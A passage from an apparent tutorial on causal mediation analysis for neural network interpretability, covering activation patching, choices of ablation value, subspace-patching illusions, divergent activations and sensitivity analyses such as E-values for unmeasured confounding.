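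Researchers can also avoid randomness by keeping the original response fixed and measuring how the patch changes the probability of each word in it. This gives an exact result, but the earlier words in the response are a mediator, because a patch early in the response would have changed them. Holding them fixed excludes any effect of the patch that runs through them.

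## Choosing the replacement activation: what the intervention really changes

Patching removes confounding because the researcher sets the mediator instead of observing it. But the result still depends on the value they choose and on what else changes with it. Bullock, Green and Ha warned psychologists in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that an experiment on a mediator goes wrong if the manipulation also changes other mediators, as the free box of vegetables might.

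Schuler and colleagues describe a programme that tries to reduce substance use among parents of young children by easing depression, parenting stress and poverty. Suppose researchers want to measure how stress affects drinking, so they give free childcare to randomly chosen parents. Childcare lowers stress by 2 points, but it also lets parents work more, which adds $100 a week to their income. If each point of stress causes one drink a week and each extra $100 prevents three, these parents have five fewer drinks a week. A researcher who attributes the whole change to stress would report 2.5 drinks per point, when the true figure is 1. The estimate is wrong even though childcare was randomly assigned, because childcare changes income as well as stress.

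In 2008, the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman raised a related objection to studies of whether obesity shortens life. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less or having surgery, and these methods may affect their health differently even if they end up at the same weight. "The effect of body weight" therefore has no definite value until the researcher says how the weight would change.

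Researchers who don't experiment on the mediator have to measure it, and a poor measurement biases the result even if nothing is confounded. In the nutrition example, the regressions gave a = 2 and b = 3.25, so 6.5 of the 12 points ran through diet. Suppose participants keep food diaries, and the random errors in the diaries vary as much as the diets do within each group. The course still appears to add two portions, because the errors average out, but the slope b is multiplied by

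variance of true diet / (variance of true diet + variance of errors) = 1/2

The indirect effect falls to 2 × 1.625 = 3.25, and the direct effect rises to 8.75. Diet's share of the total effect drops from 54 to 27 per cent, and recruiting more participants doesn't correct this error.

### One activation, many kinds of information

Patching a whole head avoids these problems as long as the claim is about the head's activation. The program stores the activation almost exactly, without the reporting errors a diary can have, and later layers respond the same way however the activation was set. The parents' extra income didn't come from their lower stress, but other components change after the patch only because the head changed, so their changes are part of its effect.

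The problems return when the claim is about a concept. Suppose a head's activation carries both whether a noun is plural and whether it names a living thing, and a researcher wants to know what the plural information does. They could patch the activation from "The keys" into a run on "The key", or they could use the activation from "The dogs". Both make the noun plural, but the second also changes it from an object to a living thing. Exercise and surgery similarly both reduce weight but differ in their other effects. The effect of the head's output is well defined once the researcher names the replacement, but the effect of the plural information isn't, because it could differ between these two patches.

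Researchers who study people sometimes accept this limit and treat a group of mediators as one composite variable, which Schuler and colleagues call analysing them *en bloc*. Patching a whole head likewise treats everything the head carries as one variable.

### Four replacement values

Researchers can take the replacement activation from a corrupted prompt, but they also use zero, the average activation over many prompts, an activation from a randomly chosen prompt (*resample ablation*), or the constant that harms the model's performance least (*optimal ablation*). Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024.

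An example shows how the four can differ. A head copies a number from the prompt, and the model outputs it. On five prompts, the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. The error is the distance between the output and the correct number, so the intact model's error is 0.

| Rule | Replacement | Average error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4.00 | What happens if the head contributes nothing at all? |
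| Resample | One of the five values, at random | 2.88 | What happens if the head carries information from another prompt? |
| Mean | 4 | 2.40 | How much does the head's variation across these prompts matter? |
| Optimal | 3 | 2.20 | How well can the model do without information from the head? |

Zero ablation removes a component's whole output, including any constant that later layers depend on. Suppose the head instead wrote 101, 102, 103, 106 and 108, and a later layer subtracted 100. The head would carry the same information, but zero ablation would give an average error of 104, while the other three rules would give the same errors as before. A large effect of zero ablation may therefore mean only that the rest of the network is adapted to a typical value that isn't zero.

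Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts, which removes the variation around that average. What it removes depends on the prompts chosen, because an average over sentences with the same template preserves whatever the template contributes. The average can also be a state that no prompt produces. For example, if a head's activations fall into separate clusters, their average may lie in the empty space between them.

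Resample ablation replaces the head's activation with one it really takes on another prompt, but the combination with the rest of the run may be new. For example, the head may carry "plural" while everything around it carries "singular". Resample ablation also replaces the removed information with information that is usually wrong, which is why its error in the example is larger than the error from the mean. When the other prompt is the matched corrupted one, resample ablation is noising, and the effect is the NIE.

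On the prompts used to find it, the optimal constant gives an average error no higher than any other constant does. It also does at least as well as resampling, whose average error is an average of the errors from several constants. But the optimal value may fall outside the range the head normally covers. A search might find a value that pushes the model towards the most common answer, so researchers should choose the constant on one set of prompts and test it on another.

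Different rules for choosing the replacement activation measure different things. To measure how much of the effect of changing a prompt runs through a head, a researcher needs the activation from the matched prompt. Optimal ablation is better for testing whether the model could do without the head, because it doesn't count the damage from a badly chosen replacement as part of the head's importance.

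### Patching along a direction

Since one activation can carry several kinds of information, researchers often try to change only one of them. They choose a direction v, an arrow of length 1 in the space of possible activations, and replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched activation = corrupted activation + (p_clean − p_corrupted) × v

Each p is an activation's position along v. The intervention would be precise if v matched the concept exactly, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can create an effect that the component doesn't normally have.

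Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (−3, 1) on the corrupted one. Later layers ignore the first number, so Makelov and colleagues would call it *causally disconnected*. The second number affects the output but is 1 on both prompts, so it is *dormant*. Another route through the network carries the difference between the prompts to the output, adding 3 to the score on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. The score is the sum of that route's contribution and the second number, which is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one.

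| Clean values patched into the corrupted run | Resulting activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, 1) | −2 |
| First number | (3, 1) | −2 |
| Second number | (−3, 1) | −2 |
| Both numbers | (3, 1) | −2 |
| The diagonal direction, which weights both equally | (0, 4) | 1 |

Patching along the diagonal sets the sum of the two numbers to its clean value, 4, and leaves their difference at its corrupted value, −4, so the numbers become 0 and 4. The prompts differed only in the first number, which has no effect, but the patch transfers half of that difference to the second number, which does have an effect. The score rises by 3, half the total effect of 6, through a component that contributes nothing to the difference between the prompts.

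Patching along the opposite diagonal, which sets the difference to its clean value and leaves the sum corrupted, produces (0, −2) and lowers the score by 3. We could therefore also describe the component as containing two mediators with effects of +3 and −3 that always cancel, like the condoms that prevent infections and encourage risk. Patching the whole component changes both mediators, while patching along one diagonal changes only one.

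This can happen in a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the 3,072-dimensional space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the indirect object task, in the part of the network that handles whether the repeated name came first or second. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others had introduced in 2023. DAS trains a direction until patching along it makes the model answer as if the chosen variable had changed.

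They tested each direction on new names and sentence templates. A 100 per cent fall in the logit difference means that, on average, the patch removed the model's preference for the right name.

| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
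| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that later layers can't receive, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The residual-stream direction barely changes under a similar test. Every direction in the residual stream is visible to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that the three name mover heads don't use. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions come from the geometry of the space and not from anything the MLP learned.

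Makelov and colleagues then studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20–35, the weight edits of Meng and colleagues had almost the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and that intervention failed almost completely without the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, which would explain why Hase and others found that causal tracing didn't always identify the best layer to edit.

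### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Inputs make activations vary both in directions the next layer uses and in directions it ignores, so a faithful direction will often include some of both. They illustrated this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. Makelov and colleagues had called the third number the faithful direction. Wu and colleagues removed its disconnected part and patched from x = 5 into x = 1. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction kept only 20 per cent of its effect and failed the test.

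That figure depends on how the direction is scaled. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, which Wu and colleagues used without rescaling. They expected that restoring its length to 1 would make the failure worse, but the patch then gives an output of 5, the full effect. The direction that Makelov and colleagues called illusory also passes when its length is restored. Because the toy network's output is a single number, it depends on only one direction, so the test can't tell any two candidates apart. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have this limitation, so the toy network is weak evidence against the GPT-2 result.

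Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider a patch that switches 4.2 per cent of answers a null result. A large percentage fall in logit difference can also reflect a tiny change in the model's output. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a patch can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual recall experiment for training a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the second answer, so it is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

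The two teams agree about much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they too could switch about 70 per cent of answers from the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4 per cent from that layer's MLP. They disagree about whether an MLP with no overall effect can still contain mediators that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, but they find cancellation unlikely because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. A researcher doesn't have to settle this before reporting a result. The 46.7 per cent is a correct measurement of the patched run, and reporting it beside the −8 per cent for the whole MLP helps keep readers from concluding that the MLP normally carries the information.

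### Activations that no prompt produces

In the two-number example, the second number is 1 on both prompts, but the patch sets it to 4. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often interventions create such unfamiliar activations and when that matters.

Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that replacing coordinates in this way will eventually produce points outside any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation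 with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into simpler features), and a version of DAS. Some studies go much further and multiply a feature by as much as 15.

Mediation analysis can't avoid unfamiliar states altogether, because the cross-world outcome puts the network in a state that neither prompt produces. The useful question is whether the unfamiliar part of that state affects the claim the researcher wants to make.

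Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless to a claim about a layer's overall computation if the layer responds as it would have without the divergence. Movement along a causally disconnected direction is harmless in this sense. So is a patch that changes a number from 2 to 7, producing a combination of values that never occurs naturally, if the layer uses only the number's sign. The same divergence may still matter for a claim about the individual multiplications inside the layer, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

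Their example of a harmful divergence is a network that takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and adds the outputs of three units. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

A positive sum means class A. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 through unit 1 and 0.5 through unit 2. Those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. Unit 3 is inactive on all four.

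To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and scores 0.5, so the network now answers A. Units 1 and 2 are both inactive, and the whole score comes from unit 3, which never contributes when the network classifies a natural input. The changed answer therefore doesn't show that the added direction is what separates the classes on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*. If the researcher moves the patched activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, the score returns to 0.

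A hidden pathway can also affect behaviour in ways the original test doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number set by the context. When that number is low, the patched network answers A, as the researcher hoped. At 0.9 it answers C, although the unpatched network wouldn't answer C at 0.9. They call this a *dormant behavioural change* and point out that nobody can test every context to rule it out.

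One remedy is to add a penalty, called the *counterfactual latent loss*, to DAS training. For each patch, the researcher collects natural activations from inputs in which the relevant variables already have the values the patch is meant to create. The penalty grows as the patched activation moves away from the average of these natural activations. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty kept patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In a small synthetic network, a version applied only to the causal directions reduced the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. The directions also transferred better to a related task they hadn't been trained on.

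Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it, and that the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful divergences. The penalty's target is an average, which can also be unnatural. In the four-number example, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

### Checks on a replacement

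Researchers can measure how far patched activations lie from natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They compare it with the distance between two samples of natural activations, because even those won't match perfectly. For an MLP, it makes sense to measure the distance after the compression to 768 numbers, so that movement in disconnected directions doesn't count. An average distance can still miss a change in a single unit like unit 3, so Grant and colleagues also suggest looking for units that are active in patched runs but inactive in natural ones. When the patch uses a direction, the researcher should also separately patch the whole component and the direction without its disconnected part, as Makelov and colleagues did.

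Another check is whether the patch changes things it shouldn't. A patch meant to change a noun from singular to plural should affect the choice between "is" and "are" and between "was" and "were", but not the choice between "is" and "was". If the tense changes too, the patch has manipulated several mediators at once, as the free childcare did.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied a broader version of this test to five language models and six tasks, including addition, science questions and indirect object identification. An automated method scored heads and MLPs on each prompt, and each circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half the prompts. For most tasks, deleting the circuit by setting its activations to zero lowered accuracy more than deleting a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs, so the circuits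 seemed to matter. But deleting a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit. With a different method for scoring components, the gap was 5.4 points.

The random control alone would have suggested, correctly, that each circuit was important to its task, but not that the same components were also important to the other tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific. Li and Subramani attribute the difference to overlap among the larger circuits, which consisted mostly of the same MLPs whatever the task.

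They also repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. This agreement is reassuring because each rule disturbs the network differently, but zero and mean ablation both replace the activation with a constant, which removes all variation between prompts. Comparing one of them with resample ablation is a more demanding test. If the rules disagree, the pattern of results can help explain why. In the copying example with 100 added, an error of 104 under zero ablation and about 2 or 3 under the other rules would show that the network depends much more on the head's typical value than on the information it carries.

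A researcher can also move the activation from its clean to its corrupted value in steps. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this for six heads in the indirect object task, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the activation had moved. A sudden jump would be a reason to look for a unit that the patch had switched on.

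## Sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding, and where networks still need it

A researcher who can only record a mediator has to assume that no unmeasured variable moves both the mediator and the outcome. In the worked system from the section on confounding, M = 0.5A + U + e₁ and Y = 0.4A + 0.6U + e₂, that assumption was false, and the regressions credited a useless mediator with an indirect effect of 0.15. Compare it with a system that has no confounder:

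M = 0.5A + e_M

Y = 0.25A + 0.3M + e_Y

Here e_M and e_Y are independent, with variances of 2 and 1.18. In both systems the treatment raises M by 0.5 and Y by 0.4. Within each treatment group, M has variance 2, Y has variance 1.36, and their covariance is 0.6. If all the noise is normally distributed, the data from the two systems are indistinguishable, however many participants there are. But the indirect effect is 0 in the first system and 0.15 in the second, so a researcher cannot use the data to test whether the assumption holds.

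In a sensitivity analysis, researchers assume various amounts of unmeasured confounding, recompute the indirect effect for each, and report how much confounding it would take to change their conclusion.

### The correlation between the error terms

Imai and colleagues measure confounding by r, the correlation between the error terms in the equations M = aA + e_M and Y = c′A + bM + e_Y. If the treatment is random and nothing unmeasured affects both M and Y, r is 0. If concern for health improves people's diets (M) and also improves their heart health (Y) in other ways, it is part of both error terms, and r is positive.

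To find the indirect effect for a given r, substitute the first equation into the second:

Y = (c′ + ab)A + (b·e_M + e_Y)

The last bracket is what remains of Y after regressing it on the treatment alone, so researchers can estimate its standard deviation, sY, and its correlation with e_M, r₀. They can also estimate sM, the standard deviation of e_M, but they can't observe s, the standard deviation of e_Y.

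Writing the covariance between the bracket and e_M in two ways gives r₀·sY·sM = b·sM² + r·s·sM, so b = (r₀·sY − r·s)/sM.

The bracket and e_Y differ only by b·e_M. If we remove from each the part that e_M predicts, the same remainder is left. Its variance is sY²(1 − r₀²) calculated from the bracket and s²(1 − r²) calculated from e_Y, so s = sY√((1 − r₀²)/(1 − r²)). Putting this into the expression for b and multiplying by a gives

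indirect effect(r) = a (sY/sM) [r₀ − r√((1 − r₀²)/(1 − r²))]

In the worked system, sM is √2, sY is √1.36, and r₀ is 0.6/√(2 × 1.36) = 0.36.

| Assumed r | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.23 |

Setting r to 0 returns Baron and Kenny's estimate. The indirect effect is zero only at the tipping point r₀, which a researcher can find by correlating two columns of residuals. Imai and colleagues also prove that every value of r between −1 and 1 is consistent with the data. The indirect effect goes to infinity as r approaches one end of that range and to minus infinity as r approaches the other.

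A correlation between error terms is hard to picture, so they also interpret r through its square, which is the share of the leftover variation in M that the confounder explains multiplied by the share it explains in Y. In the worked system, U explains half of the leftover variation in M and 26 per cent of that in Y, and 0.5 × 0.26 is about 0.13, the square of 0.36. A confounder that explained 36 per cent of each would cause the same bias.

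Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on 136 students, who watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public order report lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and they attributed 0.51 of that to a greater concern for public order. This indirect effect would change sign only if r were below −0.68. The obvious confounder is political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and, in some cases, to be more sympathetic to the Klan. That would make r positive, so the true indirect effect would be larger than the estimate.

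Other results are much more fragile. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* examined whether people moving away explained changes in the supply of doctors after Australian bushfires. Its estimates crossed zero at an r of about 0.10, and all their confidence intervals included zero even assuming no confounding.

The method assumes linear equations and a confounder that precedes the treatment, so it doesn't cover a recanting witness, such as the drinking habits that the nutrition course changes.

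### Bias formulas

Researchers may find it easier to think about the confounder than about error terms. VanderWeele (2010), in *Bias formulas for sensitivity analysis for direct and indirect effects*, gave formulas for how far a confounder with given properties would distort the two estimates. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children's Educational Attainment?* uses a simple version for a confounder that each person either has or lacks:

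B = γ × λ

Here γ is the average difference in the outcome between people with and without the confounder, and λ is how much more common the confounder is among treated than untreated people. Both compare people with the same value of the mediator. The researcher subtracts B from the direct effect. Since the total effect is fixed, the indirect effect changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

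The regressions for the nutrition course gave a direct effect of 5.5 points and an indirect effect of 6.5. Suppose regular exercise adds 10 points to a person's heart score, and that among people with the same diet, 30 per cent of those on the course exercise, compared with 50 per cent of those not on it. People who eat well without a course are more likely to care about their health, and so to exercise, just as Siri, who studied hard without quizzes, probably loved maths. The bias B is then 10 × −0.2 = −2, so the direct effect is 7.5 and the indirect effect 4.5. For the indirect effect to be zero, exercise would have to add, say, 13 points, with a gap of 50 percentage points between the groups.

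When the outcome is a yes-or-no event such as a heart attack, researchers usually report a *risk ratio*, the probability of the event in one condition divided by its probability in another. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, recommends a formula that he and Peng Ding developed for this case:

B = γλ / (γ + λ − 1)

Here γ is the largest factor by which the confounder multiplies the risk, and λ is the largest factor by which its frequency differs between treated and untreated people with the same mediator value. B is the largest factor by which such a confounder could distort the estimate. With γ = 3 and λ = 2, B is (3 × 2)/(3 + 2 − 1) = 1.5, so a confounder of that strength could produce an estimated indirect risk ratio of 1.5 when the true ratio is 1.

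Few researchers have any intuition about λ, because it describes a difference that arises only among people with the same mediator value. VanderWeele advises that λ will generally be smaller than both the ratio linking the confounder to the mediator and the ratio linking the treatment to the mediator. He suggests reporting a table of corrected estimates for a range of γ and λ values.

### The mediational E-value

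Many researchers prefer a single number to a table. If the confounder is equally strong in both respects, with γ = λ = g, the formula becomes B = g²/(2g − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives g² − 2RR·g + RR = 0, and the larger solution is

g = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

This is the *E-value*. For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. If the lower limit of the confidence interval is 1.2, the E-value for that limit is 1.69. For ratios below 1, researchers take the reciprocal first.

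VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value for total effects in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*. It is the weakest association that an unmeasured confounder could have with both treatment and outcome and still explain away the result. Smith and VanderWeele (2019) adapted it to mediator-outcome confounding in *Mediational E-values*, and they call the method approximate. The exact formula uses λ, which describes the association between the confounder and the treatment, but researchers normally interpret the E-value as an association between the confounder and the mediator.

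### What counts as a large value

Researchers have no agreed scale for judging whether an E-value is large. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours* reports a largest E-value of 1.97, for a direct effect on tobacco use, but describes its E-values as relatively small and warns readers about unmeasured confounding. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities* reports 1.92 for one indirect effect among older German women, yet describes its E-values as relatively high and reassures readers about unmeasured confounding.

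The E-value also depends only on the risk ratio, so a study that adjusted for seventy background variables and a study that adjusted for none would have the same E-value if they found the same risk ratio. The usual reply is that the E-value refers to confounding beyond the variables already in the analysis, so an E-value of 2.37 is more reassuring in the first study. That is correct, but readers then have to judge what the researchers left out, which many of them hoped the E-value would do for them.

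The German study's claim that weaker confounding could not explain the result is also a problem. An E-value of 1.92 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.30. A confounder with γ = 1.92 and λ = 1.92 could produce that risk ratio, but so could one with γ = 2.6 and λ = 1.6. A confounder with both values below 1.92 is certainly too weak, but one with a single value above 1.92 may be strong enough.

On the other hand, the E-value may overstate how vulnerable a result is to confounding. The bounds behind it limit the bias that confounding of a given strength can cause, but perhaps no actual confounder can cause that much. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* identifies a region in which the bounds for total effects are attainable, and Sjölander and Waernbaum (2024) derive better bounds for mediation in *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome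 confounding*.

Different scales can also give different impressions of the same result. *Application of an analytical framework for multivariate mediation analysis of environmental data* studied whether a set of biological markers links exposure to phthalates, a group of industrial chemicals, with the length of pregnancy. The E-value was 1.55, which seems easy for a confounder to reach. Imai and colleagues' scale makes it seem difficult, because the shares of variation that the confounder explained in the mediators and in the outcome would have to multiply to 0.187, or about 43 per cent each if the two shares were equal.

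Some researchers use their measured variables as a benchmark for unmeasured confounding. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health in Britain* removes each measured confounder from the analysis in turn, records how far the estimates move, and takes those movements as the plausible range of bias from an unmeasured one. The paper states that this assumes the unmeasured confounder is about as important as a measured one. It gives the parents' genetics as an example of a confounder it may have missed, and it isn't obvious which of the measured variables would be comparable to that.

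Removing one variable at a time can also make the benchmark too small. If education and income are closely related, dropping income has little effect because education still accounts for most of the same confounding. Similarly, removing a name mover head can have little effect because a backup head compensates. Removing related variables together gives a more cautious benchmark.

Confounding in real studies can be severe. VanderWeele describes a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy in which treated patients had fewer symptoms of depression three months later but were also more likely to be taking antidepressants. The investigators wanted to know whether the therapy worked only by getting people to take antidepressants. In a regression of symptoms on therapy and antidepressants, people on antidepressants had more symptoms, as if the drugs caused depression, probably because people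 going through a bereavement or a break-up were more likely to take them. Any sensitivity analysis of this trial would have to consider confounding strong enough to reverse the sign of b.

### How often researchers used these methods

Liu, Ulbricht and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, found 13 epidemiological studies from 2015 that used the counterfactual definitions of direct and indirect effects. Nine addressed unmeasured confounding between mediator and outcome, four of them with a sensitivity analysis and the other five with steps such as adjusting for more of the measured variables. Only three of the 13 considered error in measuring the mediator.

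These 13 were probably more careful than most, because Liu and colleagues had excluded studies that used the traditional regressions without a formal causal framework. Schuler and colleagues cite two broader reviews, one covering 206 analyses in psychology and psychiatry. In both, fewer than 5 per cent of studies included a sensitivity analysis. Leake, Moseley and colleagues (2021), in *Using Mediation Analysis to Understand How Treatments for Paediatric Pain Work*, reviewed six studies, five based on randomised trials, with 53 mediation models in total. The original researchers adjusted for mediator-outcome confounders in 21 models. They gave no argument for the absence of unmeasured confounding in any of the 53, and ran no sensitivity analysis.

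A sensitivity analysis may not be a demanding test. One study that Liu and colleagues reviewed used data on 58,322 adults to estimate how much of the link between body weight and heart disease runs through blood pressure and other metabolic factors. Its scenario for strong confounding was a variable that multiplied the risk by 1.8 and was present in 45 per cent of people of normal weight and 40 per cent of heavier people. By the standard formula for a binary confounder, this would change a risk ratio by a factor of (1 + 0.8 × 0.40)/(1 + 0.8 × 0.45) = 0.97. The estimated indirect effect of obesity through blood pressure was 1.13, so the scenario could not have removed it. The factor of 1.8 is substantial, but the five-point difference in frequency is too small for the confounder to have much effect.

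### Recorded activations and probe readings

When an interpretability researcher patches a head, r is 0 by construction because the researcher sets the mediator's value. That leaves no confounding assumption to vary, so there is no reason to compute an E-value for a patched effect.

The question of unmeasured confounding still arises when the researcher has only recordings. Fotouhi and colleagues chose to work this way when they reweighted stored responses. Someone studying a deployed model may have no choice if the company has since withdrawn the model but kept its logs.

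It also arises when the mediator is a probe's reading. Suppose a probe scores how strongly an activation represents the idea that a request is harmful. Patching the whole activation wouldn't isolate that idea, so the researcher relates the probe's score to the model's behaviour instead. But the score may vary with other information that the model uses. The probe's errors also shrink the estimate, as errors in the food diaries did. Schuler and colleagues found that the estimate shrinks by about 20 per cent when 80 per cent of the variation in a measured mediator is real rather than measurement error and the equations are linear.

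Suppose a company adds a safety instruction to a randomly chosen half of 10,000 conversations, logs a probe's harmfulness score (M) and the logit for refusing minus the logit for complying (Y) for each conversation, and then retires the model. The instruction raises M by 0.4 and Y by 0.8. Within each group, the standard deviations are 1 for M and 2 for Y, and their correlation r₀ is 0.5. The regressions give b = 1 and an indirect effect of 0.4, so the harmfulness score appears to carry half of the instruction's effect.

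The tipping point is r = 0.5, which a confounder would reach if, for example, it explained half of the leftover variation in both M and Y. A likely confounder is alarming vocabulary. The word "kill" may raise the probe's score and also trigger a refusal by another route, even when the user is asking how to kill a frozen computer program.

The company can count alarming words in its logs and adjust for them. Suppose the figures above already include that adjustment, and that the word count explained 30 per cent of the variation in M and 20 per cent of that in Y. If an unrecorded feature of the requests, such as their tone, explained the same shares of the remaining variation, r would be √(0.3 × 0.2) = 0.24. The formula then gives an indirect effect of 0.22, or 28 per cent of the total instead of 50. Error in the probe would instead make the estimate too low. If 80 per cent of the variation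 in its scores is real, the estimate of 0.4 corresponds to a true effect of 0.5 in the absence of confounding. A fair report would give these figures beside the original 0.4, with the assumptions behind each.

Fotouhi and colleagues did one step of such an analysis by comparing their estimates with and without adjustment for the topic of the conversation. Like removing a measured confounder in a study of people, this comparison indicates how much bias to expect from an unmeasured confounder as important as topic, but it doesn't give a tipping point.

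Interpretability researchers can also find the value of r, which psychologists can't. On a model they can still run, they can record a head's activations, estimate its indirect effect by regression, and then patch the same head on the same prompts. If the effects are roughly linear, the formula gives the r that reconciles the two results. In the worked system, regression gives 0.15 and patching gives 0, so r is 0.36. Repeating this for many heads would show the typical range of r. Researchers could use that range for a model that nobody can patch, if they assume that confounding is similar in the two models.

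### Models behind an interface, and comparisons between models

Many companies let outsiders send prompts to a model and read its answers, but not see its activations. Outsiders can then study only mediators that appear in the text, such as the reasoning that some models write before an answer. Researchers can set this mediator themselves if the interface lets them edit the reasoning and have the model continue from it; otherwise, they can only observe it.

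Suppose researchers find that asking a model to check its work produces more right answers, and estimate that the presence of a visible check accounts for an indirect risk ratio of 1.5. Easy questions may make both a visible check and a right answer more likely. Researchers can remove that confounder by asking each question many times and comparing attempts at the same question. But on some attempts the model may happen to begin with a good method, which would also make both more likely. If a good method raises the chance of a right answer from 10 to 90 per cent, γ is 9, and λ need only be 1.6 to explain the whole ratio of 1.5. The E-value of 2.37 would give little reassurance here, because one early step can decide the outcome almost completely, and few confounders in a health survey are that strong.

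Patching inside a model doesn't explain why models differ from one another either. Suppose that, among 20 language models, those trained on more text have stronger induction heads, and those with stronger induction heads learn better from examples in the prompt. Patching could show how much the heads contribute within each model. But companies that collect more text may also choose better text, which could improve both the heads and the rest of the network. Because nobody assigned the amount of text at random, researchers would have to vary their assumptions about confounding of the treatment (the amount of text) as well as the mediator (the strength of the heads). Schuler and colleagues mention a Bayesian method that does this for the treatment–mediator, treatment–outcome and mediator–outcome relationships at once.

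The sample in such a study is 20 models, however many prompts each one answers. If the leftover correlation between the strength of the heads and the ability to learn from examples is 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both that correlation and the tipping point run from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Researchers who can afford to train small models can assign the amount of text at random. That removes the confounding of the treatment, but the strength of the heads still develops during training instead of being assigned, like the diets of people on the nutrition course.

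## Sensitivity analysis for a patching study

Psychologists vary r, the correlation between the error terms, because they can't observe its true value. Patching fixes r at zero, but the researcher still has to choose the prompts, the replacement values and the metric, and different choices might have changed the conclusion. Sensitivity analysis can be applied to these choices instead of r. The researcher states a claim precisely enough that it could fail, lists the choices behind it, varies each one over a range fixed in advance, and reports the value at which the claim stops holding.

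A sensitivity analysis needs a claim specific enough to be wrong. "L8H6 matters to the indirect object task" is too vague, because almost any result is compatible with it. "L8H6 is one of the 26 most important heads" is specific enough, and it depends on the patching method. The head ranks first when researchers noise each head but 133rd when they denoise. The same claim about L9H9 holds with both methods, since that head ranks 12th with noising and first with denoising.

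Unlike r, a choice such as noising or denoising has no true value. A claim that fails under one setting may still be correct under another, so the researcher should state the setting in the claim.

### Sampling error first

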